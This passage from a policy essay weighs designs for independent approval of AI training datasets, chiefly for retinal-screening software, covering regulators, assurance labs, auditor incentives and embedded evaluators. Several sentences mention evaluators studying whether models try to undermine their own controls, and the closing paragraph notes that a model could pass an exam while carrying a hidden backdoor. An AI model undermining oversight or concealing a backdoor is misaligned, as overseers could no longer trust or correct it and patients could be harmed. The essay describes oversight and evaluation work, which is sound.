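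*MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) reports another recommendation, that the MHRA make AI devices identifiable after release, with version control. If an approver later withdrew a dataset, such a system would help the approver find the clinics running software trained on that dataset, provided someone had recorded which datasets went into each version.

HTN reports that in the MHRA's earlier research, 61% of respondents disagreed that Britain's current rules deal effectively with data governance and privacy, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. The proposals in the MHRA announcement would give the agency stronger enforcement powers and the public better access to safety information, but none would create a separate power to approve or reject a dataset.

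### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who decides | What they may see | Standard | Can bad data alone stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, medical devices (from August 2028) | Notified body | All datasets as far as necessary; the model as a last resort | Article 10 and medical-device law | Yes, and faulty training data require retraining |
| EU, self-assessed systems (from December 2027) | Developer; national authorities after sale | Authorities can demand the datasets | Article 10 | Before sale, only if the developer holds the system back |
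| US, medical devices | FDA | Information it requests for its review | Safety and effectiveness, often by comparison with an existing device | Only if the evidence for the device depends on them |
| US, cars | Manufacturer; federal regulator after sale | Information the regulator demands in an investigation | Federal vehicle safety standards | Not before sale |
| US, frontier models | Developer, under government pressure | Models before release; access to data unclear | Not public | No known power |
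| China, medical devices | National Medical Products Administration | The company's account of its data, and test results | Device safety and effectiveness, with voluntary dataset standards | Only through the decision on the device |
| South Korea, data certification | Designated certifier | The dataset submitted | General data quality | No |
| UK, medical devices | Approved body; manufacturer for Class I | The company's technical file | Device safety and performance | Only through the device assessment; not before sale for Class I |

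## Designs for an independent approver, their costs and the objections

Hardly anyone has proposed a body solely to approve datasets. Dataset approval exists mainly as part of product approval, where a European notified body, for example, can refuse medical software because of its data. Frank Pasquale, an American legal scholar, came close to proposing a separate approver in 2021 when he argued that companies should need a licence to collect and analyse personal data on a large scale, though he was mainly concerned with its harmful uses. Anyone designing a dataset approver therefore has to borrow from proposals for regulating whole products or companies.

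### Four designs

The most thorough approver would examine every training set along with the test set. It would receive all 82,000 of the retinal company's photographs and their records. Specialists regrading a random 5% of the photographs, at two minutes each, would need about 137 hours. EU legislators chose something like this for medical software. It is the best design for finding poisoned data, or gaps that affect too few test patients to change a score. But the approver could reject software that works well despite gaps in its training data, and it would still have to test the finished model.

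An approver that held only the test set would cost less, and companies could keep their training photographs private. The approver would run each company's software on hidden photographs from village clinics, and could refuse a product without knowing why it failed. However, it could miss a fault that affects only a small group of patients.

A third approver would certify how the company handles data. It would check how the company chooses hospitals, trains graders and separates patients, then let it add new photographs without further review. The FDA tried a version of this for medical software in 2017, when it chose nine companies for a pilot that would judge the developer more than each product. The pilot ended in 2022, when the agency concluded that a full programme would need a new law.

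Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a related approach in which a government authorises private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify AI developers or their systems. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state designate such bodies and given the developers they certified some protection in lawsuits.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a narrower proposal that Gottlieb himself made in 2026. He wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for the article supported him. Certifying the process could suit these hospitals because they hold the original patient records and use the models on similar patients. But they would be judging their own work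 unless somebody outside checked it. Gottlieb has generally favoured lighter review. In 2025 he urged the FDA to exempt more software that supports doctors' decisions, and Healthcare Dive noted that he was a partner at a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI.

The fourth design has no approver. The company publishes its data file, clinics decide whether to buy, and people harmed by the software can sue. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has proposed dividing liability among doctors, developers and health systems. It also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can shift the cost of a lawsuit onto the buyer, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) wants hospitals to use their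 buying power, and supplies a checklist to complete before a purchase and sample contract clauses that require openness from vendors.

Liability works poorly for missed eye disease. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may not lose any sight for years, and would then have to prove that a gap in the training data caused the mistake. A small company might have closed by then. People also disagree about whom the patient should sue. The MHRA (2026) summarised 761 responses to a British call for evidence. Some respondents put liability on the health professional, others on the organisation that deployed the system, and others on the manufacturer.

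| Design | What the approver examines | A fault it would probably catch | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every training set | All the photographs and their records | 6,000 pictures with no known grader | A badly trained model |
| Hold the test set | The software's answers on hidden cases | Poor results with the portable camera | Errors in a group with few test patients |
| Certify the process | Procedures and a sample of records | No rule for keeping patients separate | A bad batch from a company that followed its rules |
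| Disclosure and liability | Nothing before sale | None, though a buyer might spot a gap in the file | A false statement that nobody checks |

### The assurance laboratories

The health AI assurance laboratories were the most ambitious attempt at the second design. Leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of them in the medical journal JAMA at the end of 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI wanted roughly 30 laboratories, spread out to cover the country's regions and demographic groups. The Biden administration supported the plan, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to do the work itself.

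Opponents mostly objected to who would control the laboratories. In June 2024, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against outsourcing its role to an organisation that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. The venture capital fund a16z argued that large members such as Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic would control which products reached the market. The fund invests in health startups, so it had an interest in the outcome. In October 2025, two senior officials in the Trump administration, Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary, accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They said they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories.

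By then CHAI had already dropped the idea. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the plan collapsed near the start of 2025 and that hospitals had turned out to care more about monitoring AI after they bought it than about testing it beforehand. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

CHAI had also not settled who would pay or who the laboratories' main customers would be. About 80 people from its member organisations were still discussing both questions in October 2024. No law required a company to use a laboratory before selling its product. A mandatory approver would have customers from the first day, but its opponents would have even more reason to worry about who controlled it.

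Smaller versions of the idea still exist. The company BeeKeeper AI runs vendors' heart-failure algorithms on patient records from two medical schools, inside a secure system. The American Heart Association is working on a similar laboratory with the data company Dandelion Health. Neither has the legal power to keep a product off the market.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

A developer that chooses and pays its own examiner, as companies do with notified bodies, can switch to another if the examiner is strict. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that this matters. Factories there that are likely to cause heavy pollution have to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about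 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit system for 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473. For two years, these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

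At the other 240 plants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported only 7% of plants above the limit, while repeat measurements showed 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants in the new system also polluted less. 3ie, which helped fund the research, says the regulator began changing its rules in response.

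The trial tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell whether a central fund would work without the repeat visits. The researchers also raised the money for the fund themselves. A permanent approver would need a levy on applicants or a government budget, which could be cut, as happened to the Pentagon's test office.

A dataset approver could still copy the whole package. Every applicant would pay into a fund, the approver would assign examiners at random, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the work. Repeating the work would be easy enough for labels and searches for duplicate patients, but harder for judgements such as whether 118 diseased patients are enough. Two honest examiners could disagree on such a judgement, and a bonus for matching the second team might reward conventional answers.

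An examiner can also fail because it never looks at the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not examine the implants or the company's business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

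The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to device makers at least once every five years.

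PIP's invoices would have shown that it wasn't buying enough of the approved silicone. An approver that certifies a company's data process could make the equivalent check by asking each hospital how many photographs it had supplied and comparing the total with the number in the training set.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). These evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

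The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun this work. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data and the architecture of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

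OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access fell short of the promise.

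It is unclear how much of the training data any of these evaluators can search. Anthropic calls training information too commercially sensitive to publish and offers evaluators deep access instead, so METR may well see some of it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training". Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to undermine their controls, which depends more on tasks and graders than on the text used to train a model. Transluce's project is the closest to a dataset review, but it covers tests rather than training data. In all these cases the evaluators assess and publish, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

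Even with good access, evaluators can have trouble sharing their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

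Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Gyges doubts METR's independence for other reasons, including its staff's friendships with AI company employees and the offices it shares with some of them. He also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Unlike the Gujarat system, these arrangements have no random assignment, no central fund and no second team to repeat some of the work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for it independently.

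### Delay and fees

Official fees are much smaller than the cost of collecting data. In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charged $26,067 to review an ordinary 510(k) application, or $6,517 for a small business. Suppose the approver wants a fresh test set of 1,300 village patients. If it costs $150 to recruit and photograph each one, the photographs would cost $195,000. Two specialists grade every patient, and a third settles the 9% on whom they disagree. At five minutes per grading and $200 an hour, the grading would cost about $45,000. These prices are invented, but they suggest why a shared test set is attractive. Ten companies splitting the cost would each pay about $24,000.

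Delay can harm people as well as cost money. If clinics examine 10,000 people a year, 9% of them need a referral, and software detects 90% of those who do, a three-month delay in deploying the software would postpone the diagnosis of about 200 people. If each waited exactly three months, their waits would total about 600 months.

Suppose that one product in five has a gap in its data that would lower its sensitivity to 80% for two years before anyone noticed. Catching the gap would prevent 180 missed cases for that product, or an average of 36 per product reviewed. If each missed patient would have waited a year for another examination, the review would save about 430 months of waiting per product. On these assumptions, the review would do more harm than good. If it delayed deployment by only one month, though, it would add about 70 months of waiting and would be clearly worthwhile.

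An approver therefore needs to work quickly where patients have no other way to get an examination. It can save time by starting on the training set while the company is still building the model, instead of waiting for the finished product. Starting early also lets the company correct the data before training on them.

### Secrets, small companies and scarce examiners

A company can spend years assembling a dataset, and a leak could give a rival the benefit of that work. Patients may also object to yet another organisation seeing their records. The approver can reduce both risks by examining the data on the company's premises or in a secure system that doesn't allow copying. BeeKeeper's platform similarly lets vendors test software on hospital records that they can't take away. The approver could also answer some questions using cryptographic proofs that don't reveal any data. But an examiner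 has to see a photograph to regrade it, so confidentiality rules with serious penalties would still be necessary. Examiners should also not work for a competitor. This conflict of interest was a problem for assurance laboratories at academic medical centres that develop AI themselves.

Small developers have good reason to worry about paperwork. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, a law firm's article, argues that the FDA's approach to AI is raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a think tank, told the US health department that some manufacturers had abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation. Others design tools to avoid the agency, for example by presenting them as wellness products. A demanding dataset approver would give companies more reason to do this, so the law would have to define the products it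 covers by what they do rather than how they are marketed.

Small companies would benefit from lower fees and from access to a good test set that they could never afford to build. Large companies can already pay for their own trials, so an approver that held test sets might narrow the gap between large and small companies, but requiring every company to document every training photograph would probably widen it.

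Small buyers have a similar problem, since a village clinic can't audit a vendor. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. These hospitals would benefit most from an audit that someone else had already done.

The shortage of examiners cannot be fixed quickly. A good examiner needs to understand eye disease, statistics and machine learning, and AI companies pay such people well. The approver could divide the work among software that searches for duplicates and compares file records, ophthalmologists who regrade pictures, and statisticians who review coverage. It could also begin with a few kinds of product, such as software that makes a diagnosis without a doctor. Covering every product at once would force it to choose between long queues and superficial checks.

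### Shared tests and shared flaws

Once an approver has a standard test, companies will build their products to pass it. This is harmless, and even useful, if the test resembles the intended use. But if most of the test photographs come from large hospitals, as in China's standard retinal set, companies have little reason to spend money on making their software work in villages. Hiding the cases prevents memorisation but doesn't stop companies from learning which kinds of patient make up most of the test. The approver should publish the mix of patients it intends to test, so that doctors can object to it, and change the mix when clinics report problems that the test missed.

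Approved training sets carry a different risk. If the approver accepts one set of photographs, many companies may use it because that is cheaper than getting another approved, and their products will tend to fail on the same patients. Suppose two products each miss 10% of diseased patients, and a patient tested by one gets a second opinion from the other. If the products' errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss her disease is 1%. If they learned exactly the same errors from the same data, the second opinion doesn't help and the chance remains 10%.

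Even without an approver, developers already build on the same public datasets and models. An approver's register would at least show which products used a faulty set. The approver could also encourage variety by approving several sets from different hospitals.

### False assurance

A certificate can lead clinics to stop checking datasets themselves, which leaves patients worse off if the clinics' checks were better than the approver's. Suppose 20% of datasets have a serious fault, and clinics' own enquiries would lead them to reject half of those. About 11% of the datasets behind the software they buy would then be faulty. Now suppose clinics stop making enquiries and rely on an approver that wrongly refuses 5% of sound datasets. If the approver catches 70% of the faulty ones, about 7% of approved datasets will be faulty. If it catches only 40%, almost 14% will be faulty, which is more than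 when clinics made their own enquiries.

Even a mediocre approver would be an improvement for village clinics, which can hardly check anything themselves. A large hospital with its own data scientists has more to lose from relying on one. The approver can limit the damage by stating on the certificate what it did not check and when the approval expires.

Many people who answered the MHRA's call for evidence wanted continuous monitoring as well as approval, as does Britain's National Commission. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, considers the FDA's checks before sale necessary but not sufficient, and proposes inspecting devices in use when there are objective reasons to doubt that their output is consistent. If a budget can't cover both, the better choice depends on the harm. Monitoring suits faults that appear quickly and do little damage to each patient, but it is a poor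 substitute for checking beforehand when a patient could lose her sight before anyone noticed the fault.

### Models with no single use

A developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the ways customers will use it, so an approver has no single use against which to judge the data. The same model might summarise a contract and answer a question about a patient's eyes. No approver could determine whether trillions of words are representative of every task, and separate approval for each task would be unworkable.

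An approver could instead review the original training data and the product's data separately. It would check the original data only for material that is unacceptable in any use, such as images of child abuse, poisoned documents or detailed knowledge about biological weapons. The company that turns the model into a medical product would then apply for approval of that product's data. If the retinal company used a general-purpose model to read photographs, the approver would examine the pictures used to adapt it and test the adapted model on village patients whose data the company had not seen. Because the company could not show that the original data were representative, the approver would have to rely more on the test and include more of the dangerous cases in it.

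Independent approval of datasets works for a company that sells a medical product. It doesn't help when a patient uploads a photograph of her eye to an ordinary chatbot, because nobody has offered the chatbot for that purpose and nobody applies for approval. The chatbot's developer could test how it handles such requests, or make it recommend an examination, but these are decisions about the model's behaviour and would be almost the same whatever data it was trained on.

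Some researchers would drop the idea of a fixed intended use and license clinical AI more like a nurse practitioner, with supervision that depends on the task. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a proposed federal framework for AI that works with little or no supervision would rest on a statute passed by Congress, because an executive order can't override state law on its own.

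Licensing is attractive because medical boards rely on exams and supervised practice, and don't examine every book a doctor has read. But a board can reasonably assume that a doctor who passes has ordinary human abilities that the exam didn't test, such as noticing that a photograph shows the wrong eye. A model can pass the same exam without those abilities, or with a backdoor. Longer supervision would reveal many ordinary weaknesses, but somebody would still need access to the training data to look for a deliberately hidden one.
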